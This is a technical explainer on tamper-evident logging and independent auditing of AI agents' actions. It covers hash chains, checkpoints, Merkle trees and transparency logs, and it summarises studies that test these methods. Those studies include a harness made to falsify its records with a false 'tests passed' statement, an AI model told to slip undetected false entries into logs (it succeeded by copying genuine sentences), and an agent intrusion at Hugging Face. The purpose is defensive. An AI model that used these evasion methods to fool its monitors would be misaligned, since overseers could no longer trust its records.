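If the agent sends 400 documents a month and each takes 20 seconds to check, approving every one takes about two hours and 13 minutes a month. People who face many similar requests may start approving them without reading them, which is often called approval fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too readily.

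Zhao and colleagues argue that approving every action may invite automation bias, and they recommend approving a defined batch instead, which an auditor can still check. Their argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements. Batches of ten would reduce 400 requests to 40, but a person might skim ten documents as carelessly as one, and each mistaken approval could release more documents. It would be reasonable to batch routine documents for a known recipient and require separate approval for new recipients.

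The firm could test this on its own staff by occasionally inserting a request with a wrong recipient, blocking the email whatever the answer, and comparing how often people refuse under each arrangement. The authorization server should also log refusals and the time between showing a request and receiving the answer. An approval of 20 documents after one second suggests that nobody read them, though a delay of five minutes might only mean that the approver was away from the screen. A month with no refusals could mean that the agent was reliable or that the approver wasn't paying attention.

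### What the person understood

Even a perfect grant shows only that someone using an account approved certain arguments at a certain time, not what that person understood. Zhao and colleagues' proofs assume that the person was the account's holder, but in an office it might have been a colleague at an unlocked computer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and remain aware of automation bias. Zhao and colleagues note that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness. The requirement starts on the same dates as the logging duties.

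A well-designed approval page can at least help people check what they are approving. A hash is useful to an auditor but means nothing to Alvarez, who needs to see the document's name and be able to open it. If the agent supplies the name, it could label a client's medical report "summary.pdf", so the server should fetch the file itself, calculate the hash and let Alvarez open that same file. The server could also record whether he opened it. That would be better evidence of a review than the approval alone, although he might still have misread the document.

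## Protecting records against later changes

An auditor may not read the March records until July, and the people who run the logs could change them in the meantime. If someone at the firm learned that the 6 March email to press@example.net had no grant, they could change its recipient in the harness log, delete the entry, or add a grant with a false date. Five measures address this and build on one another: append-only storage, a hash chain, signatures, checkpoints that another party holds, and a public transparency log. Append-only storage makes changes harder, while the other four only reveal them.

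### Append-only storage

Append-only storage allows entries to be added but not altered or deleted. It protects a log from software faults and from staff without administrator rights. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting an entry, so cryptography can't replace append-only storage. Preventing deletion takes a physical medium such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

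When software enforces the append-only rule on ordinary disks, an insider with full access may be able to turn off that enforcement. An administrator could also copy the log to a new append-only store and leave out an entry. An auditor can't tell from an exported file whether either happened.

### A hash chain with four entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on all the entries before it:

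hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is an entry, hᵢ is the hash stored with it, and h₀ is a string of zeros. Suppose the harness log has four entries. The hashes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after a change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 March, email to counsel@lawfirm.example | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 6 March, email to press@example.net | 9c07 | 71d4 |
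| 3 | 9 March, email to counsel@lawfirm.example | 52de | 0ab9 |
| 4 | 10 March, email to expert@witness.example | b86e | e35c |

If someone changes the recipient in entry 2 to the outside lawyer but leaves the stored hashes alone, an auditor can detect the change by recalculating the hash of entry 2, which gives 71d4 instead of the stored 9c07. If the person also replaces 9c07 with 71d4, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the auditor gets 0ab9 instead of the stored 52de.

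The log's owner can then replace every later hash with the value in the right-hand column. This takes a computer a fraction of a second, and the altered log passes every check. Only someone who kept the original last hash, b86e, can detect the change, because the log now ends in e35c. To find out which entry changed, that person would also need an older copy of the log or earlier hashes.

Cutting off the end is even easier because nothing has to be recalculated. If the owner deletes entries 3 and 4, the log ends in 9c07 and is still valid. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes this weakness in the audit log of its own system, which screens gene-editing plans from AI agents. The beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain, so a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. An outsider therefore needs the number of entries as well as the last hash, in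 this case "4 entries, b86e".

### Signatures and stolen keys

If the harness signs each new hash, an intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the secret key can no longer recalculate the chain unnoticed. Some systems instead use a message authentication code (MAC), which is computed from the data and a key that the writer and the checker share. Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, so MACs suit checks inside a firm better than disputes between firms.

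Neither method protects against changes by whoever controls the key. The firm could change entry 2, recalculate the chain and sign it again. It could also delete entries 3 and 4 without signing anything, because its old signature on 9c07 remains valid.

An intruder may also steal the key. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap way to protect the entries that a machine wrote before someone broke into it. The machine and a trusted server elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₀. For each entry j, the machine computes a MAC with the current key. It then replaces that key with its hash and erases the old one:

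codeⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, hⱼ), then Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Suppose an intruder breaks in after entry 300 and finds the key for entry 301. The hash function can't be reversed, so the intruder can't recover the key for entry 300 or forge a code for it. The trusted server can recalculate every key from A₀ and check the whole log. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, each entry's encryption key also comes from Aⱼ, so the intruder can't read the older entries. The intruder can still delete them but can't write valid replacements, so the server will detect the loss when the machine next contacts it. The intruder can forge any entry from 301 onwards.

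The method protects better against an intruder than against the firm itself, since a firm that secretly kept a copy of A₀ could regenerate every key. The method also depends on the trusted server. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik identify problems with relying on such servers and propose a different form of authentication.

### Checkpoints and timestamps

A checkpoint contains the number of entries and the latest hash, and usually a time. If the firm sends "4 entries, b86e" to its customer on the evening of 10 March, it can't later alter or remove any of those entries without the customer being able to tell.

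Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes this arrangement for an open-source tool that keeps a hash-chained log of an agent's actions. An operator could delete a day of embarrassing entries and rebuild the chain, so the design calls for an outside "witness" that regularly stores the entry count and the latest hash. A witness run by the operator would give a customer no proof. The tool's developer, Brian Kuan, has a commercial interest in this argument because he plans to fund his work by running a witness service, but the four-entry example supports it.

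A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. If the firm makes one checkpoint each evening, it can remove a morning entry at any time before that evening's checkpoint. It could also delay a checkpoint while it edits the log, so the holder should treat a late one as a warning.

Regular checkpoints also help expose false dates. Suppose the firm adds a grant on 20 March and dates it 6 March. The new entry comes after all the entries that the 6 March checkpoint covers, so an auditor can see that the authorization server didn't log it that day. If the firm inserted the grant among the earlier entries instead, they would no longer match the hash in the checkpoint.

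The holder can also be someone other than a customer. A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the current time, without seeing the data behind it. Its signature on a log's hash is evidence that the log existed in that form by that time, but not that the entries are true or that the events happened when the log says they did. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) suggests publishing checkpoints in a newspaper, which would let anyone check a log against them without the log keeper's help.

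Someone also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log keeper who knows that nobody will ever check a particular checkpoint is free to tamper with the entries it covers. Random checks can deter repeated tampering. If each of 20 changes has an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance that all of them go undetected is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

### Merkle trees

Checking an old entry against the latest checkpoint in a hash chain means recalculating every later link. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of the four entries, the tree's top hash, or root, is:

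root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

The root is then the hash in the checkpoint. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the firm supplies the entry, the hash a, and the combined hash H(c ‖ d). The auditor hashes entry 2 to get b, combines it with a, combines the result with H(c ‖ d), and compares the final value with the root. The proof needs two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. An inclusion proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up.

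Take a log of 17,600 entries, the approximate number of actions that Kuan, quoted by Help Net Security, gives for an autonomous agent's intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026:

2¹⁴ = 16,384 < 17,600 ≤ 32,768 = 2¹⁵

The proof therefore needs at most 15 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes up at most 480 bytes. With a hash chain, checking the first entry would require data from all 17,599 later entries, which comes to about 563 kilobytes even at 32 bytes each.

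The difference in proof size grows with the log. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their proofs can contain up to twice as many hashes as the simple proofs described above because they also include a path to the newest entry. Their prototype logged 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than a document agent would need.

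A Merkle tree also makes it easy to show that a log has only grown. Suppose the customer holds a checkpoint from when the log had two entries, with the root H(a ‖ b). Once the log has four entries, the firm supplies H(c ‖ d). If the customer hashes the two values together and gets the new root, the first two entries haven't changed.

### Public transparency logs

Checkpoints also don't prevent the firm from showing different logs to different people. It could keep one version with the 6 March email for a regulator and another without it for the customer, and send each recipient the checkpoints that match their version. Both versions would verify, so the regulator and the customer would discover the deception only if they compared checkpoints.

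A public transparency log gives everyone the same list to check. The best-known model is Certificate Transparency, which covers the digital certificates that browsers use to identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of certificates that anyone can audit and search for suspect certificates. An operator could publish its checkpoints in a similar log while keeping the records private.

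The table compares these measures for entries older than the latest checkpoint. It assumes that someone checks the log and that the public log's operator is honest.

| What happens | Hash chain alone | With signatures | With an outside checkpoint | With a public log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry and leaves the hashes | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| An intruder without the key recalculates the chain | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
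| The key holder recalculates the chain and signs again | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone cuts off the end | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| The firm shows different logs to different people | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed if the holders compare checkpoints | Exposed |
| Nobody records the event | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

### The SCITT architecture

SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, extends the idea from certificates to signed statements of any kind. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, designed it mainly for statements about software, such as lists of a program's components. It has three main roles:

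1. An issuer signs a statement. At the firm, this could be the record of one email.
2. A transparency service checks the signature and its own published rules for admission, adds the statement to an append-only log, and returns a signed receipt. The receipt includes a proof that the statement is in the log.
3. A relying party, such as an auditor, checks the statement and the receipt, and can do so without contacting the service.

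The service must not change, delete or reorder statements, and must show everyone the same sequence. It must also keep enough information for auditors to repeat the checks it uses to admit statements. In the standard's sample receipt, the log has eight entries and the proof has three hashes, the number expected for a Merkle tree of that size.

Even with receipts, an auditor can't assume by default that a log lists statements in the order they were signed, because issuers sign statements before submitting them. P-7 requires approval before sending, but the positions of a grant and an email in such a log wouldn't by themselves show that the approval came first.

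According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, the SCITT architecture was published as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, in June 2026. By late November, a companion specification for the service's programming interfaces was in the final editing queue. The page also listed 39 related documents, many of them individual proposals for recording what AI agents do. An operator can therefore cite a published standard for SCITT, but not yet for using SCITT to record agent actions.

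One of these proposals, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), makes the agent's operator the issuer and an independent "evidence custodian" the transparency service. Each record has a sequence number and a link to the previous record, and the custodian must reject any record that doesn't fit the sequence. The guarantees against tampering are void if the operator is also the custodian. They also fail if the two collude, which Emirdag calls the fundamental limitation of any two-party system. These details come from the April version, and a newer one appeared on 12 October.

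### Disclosing one entry without the rest

An operator can show an auditor one email without revealing the rest of the log by handing over the record of tx-19, the inclusion proof and the checkpoint. The other entries stay private, except that the proof includes the hash of the neighbouring entry. Someone who guessed that entry's content could use the hash to confirm the guess, unless the harness added a secret random value before hashing.

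*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype agent logger that encrypts each event's content separately. The chain and the Merkle tree cover only short records containing hashes of the contents. The logger derives a key for each batch of events from a master key, and a key for each event from the batch key. An auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 receives three keys, decrypts those events, and checks that their contents match the hashes in the log.

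Anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch. Deleting one event's key isn't enough to erase that event, because the operator could generate the key again from the batch key. The operator also has to destroy the batch key or encrypt it again in a way that prevents this.

For the March claim, an auditor needs every external email, so the firm also has to show that it hasn't left any out. In Crosby and Wallach's method, the harness marks each external email as it logs it, and the tree marks every branch that contains one. The firm then discloses the marked branches and gives only a hash and the label "unmarked" for the others. The tree's hashes cover the labels, so changing one later would change the root. The auditor can confirm that the list contains every marked entry, but not that the harness marked the emails correctly.

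Operators can also remove sensitive values before signing. Emirdag requires this for payments and regulated data, and the record keeps a hash of each removed value so that an authorised person can check it later. The draft specifies a plain SHA-256 hash with no secret random value, so someone could still recover email addresses and account numbers by hashing guesses and comparing the results.

### Remote attestation

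Any software with access to the signing key can produce a valid signature, so the signature doesn't show which program wrote an entry. Remote attestation can help identify the program. Secure hardware in the machine stores measurements of the software, typically hashes, and signs them. Someone elsewhere checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of a published version. If they match, that version was running when the hardware took the measurements.

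Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest applying this to the component that an agent's tool calls pass through, which would make it harder for an operator to run a modified version that skips the log. They leave this for future work and note that an attacker might still steal the attestation key or use a route outside the protected component. For the document agent, webmail could be such a route.

"Attestation" can also mean a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met, a definition Birkholz and colleagues quote from an international standard. Operators should watch for this meaning because a supplier that offers "an attestation" of its logging may mean a signed letter, with no hardware involved.

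### Tests on agent logs

Two recent projects tested these methods on logs for AI agents. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, proposes signed records of the human decisions about whether a halted agent may resume, and stores them in a chain protected by a secret key. The tests used logs of ten entries and five kinds of tampering:

- changing a field in a middle entry
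- deleting a middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing an entry's authentication code with random characters
- forging the first entry's code and copying the forgery into the second entry

Each attack ran 100 times, and the software detected all 500 attempts. This is good evidence that the software works as designed, but repeating the same attack 100 times adds little to running it once. The tests didn't include cutting off the end of the log or an attacker who had the key. Deleting the last entry would leave nine entries with valid codes, and an attacker with the key could rewrite all ten.

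Bindschaedler and colleagues generated an artificial log of 10,000 events and attacked it at ten positions, including the last two in the log. They added the protections one at a time, ending with "anchoring", which stores a checkpoint on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls.

| Attack | Hash chain alone | Plus Merkle tree | Plus anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
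| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Present a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain could not detect changes to the last event because each event stored only the hash of the one before it, so no later hash covered the final event. The Merkle tree solved this by covering all the events in each batch of 100 with a root hash, but an operator who could also rebuild the tree could still change events undetected unless there was an outside checkpoint to compare against.

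The protection adds little time or storage. The median time to record an event rose from 20.3 microseconds for a plain log to 47.6 with everything switched on, an increase of about 27. The paper's abstract gives about 48 microseconds as the added time, but that is the total in the paper's own measurements. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the system prepared and signed a blockchain entry at the end of each batch. A live system could do this in the background.

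Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected these costs from assumed prices and 100 transactions on a test network. At one event per second, someone would have up to 100 seconds to change an event before the next checkpoint. Batches of 1,000 would cost a tenth as much but extend that window to about 17 minutes.

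Most operators probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one only for parties that haven't agreed in advance on a neutral third party. They say a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have. The firm and its customer could name the authority or log in their contract. With any of these methods, the firm still has to keep the full records, because a lost log can't be restored from a checkpoint.

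### Is a signed log enough?

People often don't know that an email will cause trouble until days or weeks after it is sent. If the harness automatically records the email in a signed log and a checkpoint leaves the firm within minutes, it is too late by then to hide the email. An operator could therefore argue, with some justification, that an auditor should ask for nothing more than a signed log with outside checkpoints.

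But these methods protect only what the harness wrote, so they can't reveal an event it never recorded. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey warns that such logs don't help if the machine was already writing false entries. The later designs have the same limit. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can sign false statements or register only some of their statements, and Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal. In at least one test, false records passed verification against their own hash chain.

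A gap in sequence numbers between 17 and 19 shows that record 18 is missing, but an event that was never recorded leaves no gap because it never received a number. If logging had failed on 6 March, or someone had switched it off for that email, the harness log would still run from 4 March to 9 March with consecutive numbers, valid hashes, good signatures and matching checkpoints. No further check of that log could reveal the missing event, and researchers have proved more generally that a log's integrity can't establish its completeness.

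The gateway's entry for 6 March would reveal the missing email, but the firm could delete that entry too, and the two logs would then match. The gateway log therefore needs its own checkpoints, held by someone outside the firm.

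## Keeping an independent record outside the agent's software

The mail gateway is a second writer, meaning a system outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the agent's actions. When an agent edits files or queries databases, its actions may not pass through such a system, and the operator then has to add one.

Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor can't support a claim about every action without evidence that would expose an unrecorded violation. They use the same reasoning as in their proof about approvals. If the agent sent three approved emails in March and an unapproved fourth that the harness didn't record, the harness log and the grant log would be the same as if it had sent only the first three.

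The gateway log would settle the matter by listing the fourth email. The proof assumes that an independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and it shows only that such evidence is necessary, not that it is sufficient. If the agent can send email through a webmail site, the gateway log isn't enough either.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the harness write a hash-chained entry whenever information moves, for example from a web page to the model or from a conversation into long-term memory. The entries go to a store that the agent can't modify, which protects them if malicious text on a web page takes control of the agent. They also help an investigator trace which text led to an action. But the harness still writes every entry, so the record isn't independent of it. The design also doesn't cover a compromised harness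 or an operator who can rewrite the store.

### Five places for a second writer

A proxy between the harness and the model copies each request and reply as it passes them on. It captures every tool call the model requests, including calls that the harness refuses or leaves out of its log. But it doesn't record what the harness does next. The harness could change the recipient before sending an email, or send an email the model never requested. Tool results also reach the model through the harness, so if the harness reports a failed delivery as a success, the proxy will record the false result.

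The operating system can record the programs an agent starts, the files it changes and the connections it opens. *AgentSight* (2025) does this with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the operating system's core. *AgentSight* also intercepts the agent's encrypted traffic with the model, so an investigator can compare the model's instructions with what the computer did. This method suits coding agents, which do much of their work on one machine. It is less useful when an agent calls a remote service, because the machine's records may show a connection to that service but not what the service did.

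A gateway that every action of one kind must pass through can record the action's arguments and block it. It has no record of attempts that never reached it or actions that took another route. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for systems with several agents, proposes recorders at five such points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers events as they pass, which makes it possible to detect later removals from the record, but not actions that bypass all the recorders.

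The service that receives a request can also record it, as specified in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026). In *Notarized Agents* (2026), each service signs a receipt for the interaction, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The operator can't forge these receipts, but an auditor would need the owner's help to read them. Each receipt also covers only one service, and services have to agree to take part. A bank might agree to do so for payments, but few email recipients would have a reason to.

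The model provider may store its own copy of each request and reply, which the operator can't rewrite. Like a proxy's copy, it covers only model traffic. It also leaves out any work the agent does with another provider's model or with a model on the firm's own machines.

| Place | What it records | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between harness and model | Requests, replies and requested tool calls | Whether and how the harness carried out a call | The operator |
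| Operating system | Programs, file changes and connections | What happened inside remote services | Administrators of the machine |
| Gateway | Actions that pass it, with their arguments | Other routes; attempts that stopped earlier | The operator's staff who run the gateway |
| Receiving service | Requests as they arrived | Requests to other services | The receiving organisation |
| Model provider | Requests and replies to its own models | Actions outside the model; other providers' models | The provider |

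The best place for a second writer depends on the claim. For the March claim it is the gateway, because that claim concerns emails that left the firm. For a claim such as "the agent never tried to email a newspaper", the firm would also need a record of model traffic, because an attempt that the harness blocked would never reach the gateway.

A record of model traffic is also much more intrusive than the gateway log, because it contains employees' instructions and the text of any documents the agent read. The gateway log can be limited to recipients, times and hashes. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention.

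### The cost of a gate before tool calls

Aegis is the program that Nian and colleagues used to show that recording full arguments adds little delay. It intercepts the model's tool calls before they reach the tools. It extracts the text in each call's arguments, scans it for signs of danger and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It signs a record of each decision and links the records in a hash chain.

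At the median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, a task with 30 tool calls would take about a quarter of a second longer, which an employee would hardly notice. The slowest 5% of calls took at least 14.7 milliseconds and the slowest 1% at least 23.1.

Wrong decisions may be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, it would flag about five of the document agent's 400 emails a month, and someone would have to review them. The harmless calls in the test were mostly routine operations such as database queries and file reads, so the rate for emails could be different. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, but that is weak evidence that it would stop attacks its developers didn't think of. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that independent replication would strengthen it.

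*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a longer median time, 53 milliseconds over 1,000 decisions, for the Open Agent Passport, which also checks each call against a policy and signs a record of the decision. That is still only about 5% of a one-second model reply. The two tests used different software and conditions, so they don't show which design is faster.

A gate provides an independent record only if the harness can't bypass it. In Aegis, a software library extracts the call and sends it to the gate over the network. If that library runs inside the harness, someone could modify the harness to skip it. The operator can prevent such a bypass by giving the tool's credentials only to the gate, so that the mail service rejects any request directly from the harness.

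### How the Hearsay study worked

*Hearsay* is the most detailed test of a second writer for agents. Dai and colleagues posted it in September 2026 and added further runs in November. The name comes from the courtroom rule that what a party says about its own conduct doesn't prove it.

The study used five harnesses for coding agents. Aider, cline and opencode are products for programmers, while SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent are research tools. The agents worked on 14 tasks of up to seven minutes each. Eight tasks used small programs with invented data to recreate faults from real incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems.

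Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro, for 140 runs per model. Three of the harnesses also ran every task twice with GPT-5.5, which added 84 runs. The researchers registered their procedures and predictions before each experiment. Of the 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held as written, and the researchers list the other 14.

One system kept its ledger outside the harness, the software that runs the agent, with recorders at two points that a harness must use to do any work. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply. A second recorder, on the computer where the agent worked, logged every program that started and every file that changed. Another process copied the harness's own record as it was written, so that later edits could be detected. The ledger was an append-only database with a hash chain, and a public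 service timestamped its latest entry.

Dai and colleagues build on work such as PeerReview, a 2007 system by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel for accountability in distributed systems, where many computers work together. In that approach, each party keeps its own record of what happened. When an AI agent runs, the harness is often the only party that keeps a record, so Dai and colleagues added the missing recorders.

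### Sixteen frameworks with no second writer

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework's own software wrote it. Only one of those logs had a checksum, which the same software produced. The other thirteen frameworks had nothing similar.

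An AI model examined each framework in three separate passes, citing a file and line for every judgement, and the majority judgement was used. A model from another company reached the same judgement on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. People checked a sample of the study's judgements about other features of the frameworks, but not this one. They agreed with the model on 26 of 33 (79%), just short of the 80% threshold set in advance, so the researchers draw no conclusions about those other features.

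The finding covers public code up to August 2026, but not closed products such as Claude Code. Four of the sixteen projects had five or fewer changes in the previous year. An operator can also add a gateway or proxy that the framework doesn't include, as the firm did for email.

A separate survey, *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), found that 40% of the projects it examined kept no log of security events and 5% kept a tamper-evident one. The 5% doesn't necessarily conflict with the zero in *Hearsay*, because a harness can write a tamper-evident log about itself, while Dai and colleagues looked for something an outsider could check against a record from another source.

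### False records with valid hash chains

To test whether a hash chain would expose a harness that falsifies its record, Dai and colleagues added one to aider's record and then made aider write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In the other 14, it added a statement the model had never written, which said that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed.

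The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected. Comparison with the outside ledger exposed all 28 and found no discrepancies in aider's 28 honest records from the Claude Sonnet 5 runs. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the test with the harness cut off from every network route except the proxy.

### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records

The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection, so the record looks as if the agent made only one request and carried it out.

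SWE-agent's saved records were missing 37 (9%) of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 sent, with gaps in 19 of 28 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 included an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and two remain unexplained.

The 35 rejected calls never ran, so the records left out only attempted actions, but these can matter as much to an investigator as completed ones. Suppose the document agent asked in one reply to email the same file to the outside lawyer and to a newspaper. If the harness rejected that reply and the agent then asked only for the email to the lawyer, a log like SWE-agent's would not include the request to email the newspaper.

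In the comparison, the number of SWE-agent records with misleading gaps or labels varied by model: 4 of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. An operator that changes models could therefore get a less complete log without changing any logging code. Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

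### Comparing the two accounts

Two records of the same run are of little use until someone compares them in both directions. Dai and colleagues did this with software, in four steps:

1. Split the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool result. Each record format needs its own rule for this, 15 to 26 lines of code long.
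2. Take each unit in the ledger and look for it in the record. If it isn't there, the harness omitted it.
3. Take each unit in the record and look for it in the ledger. If it isn't there, the harness added or changed it.
4. Remove the exemptions, which are units that a harness has a legitimate reason to write itself, such as a note that the run has ended.

If L is the set of units in the ledger, R the set in the record and X the exemptions, the comparison gives:

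omitted = L \ R

added or changed = R \ (L ∪ X)

The backslash means "without", so L \ R contains the ledger's units without those that also appear in the record. An invented example for the document agent shows the possible results:

| Outside ledger | Harness record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests: send summary to counsel@lawfirm.example | The same request | Match |
| Model requests: send summary to press@example.net | Nothing | Omitted |
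| Model requests: send report to expert@witness.example | Send report to counsel@lawfirm.example | Changed |
| Nothing | Model's text: "I checked the recipient with Alvarez" | Added |

The changed recipient causes two mismatches between the ledger and the record. The original request appears only in the ledger, and the false one that replaced it appears only in the record. An auditor who looked only for requests missing from the record would find the first mismatch but might not notice the second.

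The software exempts a unit based on where it is in the record and how it got there, not its wording. If the software exempted anything containing the phrase "run ended", a dishonest harness could get a false statement exempted by including that phrase.

### Results on altered records

To measure how well the comparison works, Dai and colleagues copied real records and made one change in each copy. They removed a unit, altered one (for example, by turning a failed test into a pass) or added something that never happened. They refined the changes until an AI model shown both versions could no longer reliably pick out the altered one. Human and AI readers later missed many of the same changes.

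| Records | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, held out | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

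The first row is the least informative because the software could compare each altered copy with its original, which a real auditor wouldn't have. For the held-out records, the software read one record at a time and found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changed units and 38 of 43 additions.

A serious qualification is that the software flagged 37 of the 115 honest held-out records, almost a third, when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause. The last tool result of a run often isn't sent back to the model, so it appears in the harness's record but not in the proxy's log. The researchers had foreseen this for one record format but not for two others. They added exemptions after reading the records, which cut the false alarms to one, so that lower figure alone couldn't show how the method would perform on new records.

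Dai and colleagues designed the GPT-5.5 test to answer that question, fixing every rule and exemption before the first run. The software found all 19 additions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 omissions, and it raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of those 84, but these were correct reports of SWE-agent's missing tool calls.

Zero false alarms could also mean that the rules were too loose to catch anything. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger from a different task, and the software flagged every one. Even if the 84 records were independent, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. The records were not fully independent, because they came from only 14 tasks and three harnesses.

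The scoring of the later runs with cline and opencode needed a correction because the original scoring program couldn't properly read opencode's exported database and found only three of eight omissions. After the researchers decoded the export, the program found all eight. The table's 52 of 56 includes this correction. Without it, the figure would be 47 of 56.

Because the comparison produced 37 false alarms, an operator should test it on ordinary runs before relying on it. The operator and auditor should then agree on the exemptions before the period the claim covers begins. Otherwise, the operator could dismiss an awkward finding as another harmless effect of the harness.

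### Reused sentences and other gaps

Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 records without being detected. The model wrote new text for 65 of the entries, and the software caught all of them. For the other 35, it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all 35 entries passed the first version of the check.

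This is because the formula uses sets, which don't count copies, so a sentence that appears once in the ledger matches any number of copies in the record. For example, in the document agent's record, a genuine tool result for one email, such as "delivery accepted", could appear again after another email that never went out.

The researchers had also built a stricter check that lets each ledger entry match only one unit in the record. They repaired a gap in it after the first 50 attempts, and it then caught all 50 attempts in the second round, even though the attacking model had information about the repair. The stricter check wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records, while the original version flagged none.

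A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs with mini-swe-agent, the researchers altered the harness so that a failed test would look like a pass to both the model and the record. This happened in 11 runs. A proxy alone would have missed all 11 false results, because it logged what the harness sent to the model. The recorder on the computer caught them all because it had logged the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. It raised no false alarms on 14 ordinary runs.

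Both recorders would miss some false entries. The comparison doesn't check user prompts, because the harness writes them and neither recorder can confirm what the person typed. A harness could therefore record a false instruction from Alvarez to email the newspaper. The comparison can also miss changes to the final tool result. One of the two alterations that the GPT-5.5 test missed changed a failed test to a pass in the last result of a run. The exit code could expose that change, but not changes to the rest of the text.

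The ledger was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked. Two of the harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step, and the copying process kept each version. The essential content was only 1.08 times the size of the records, so a better storage method could remove most of the excess. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

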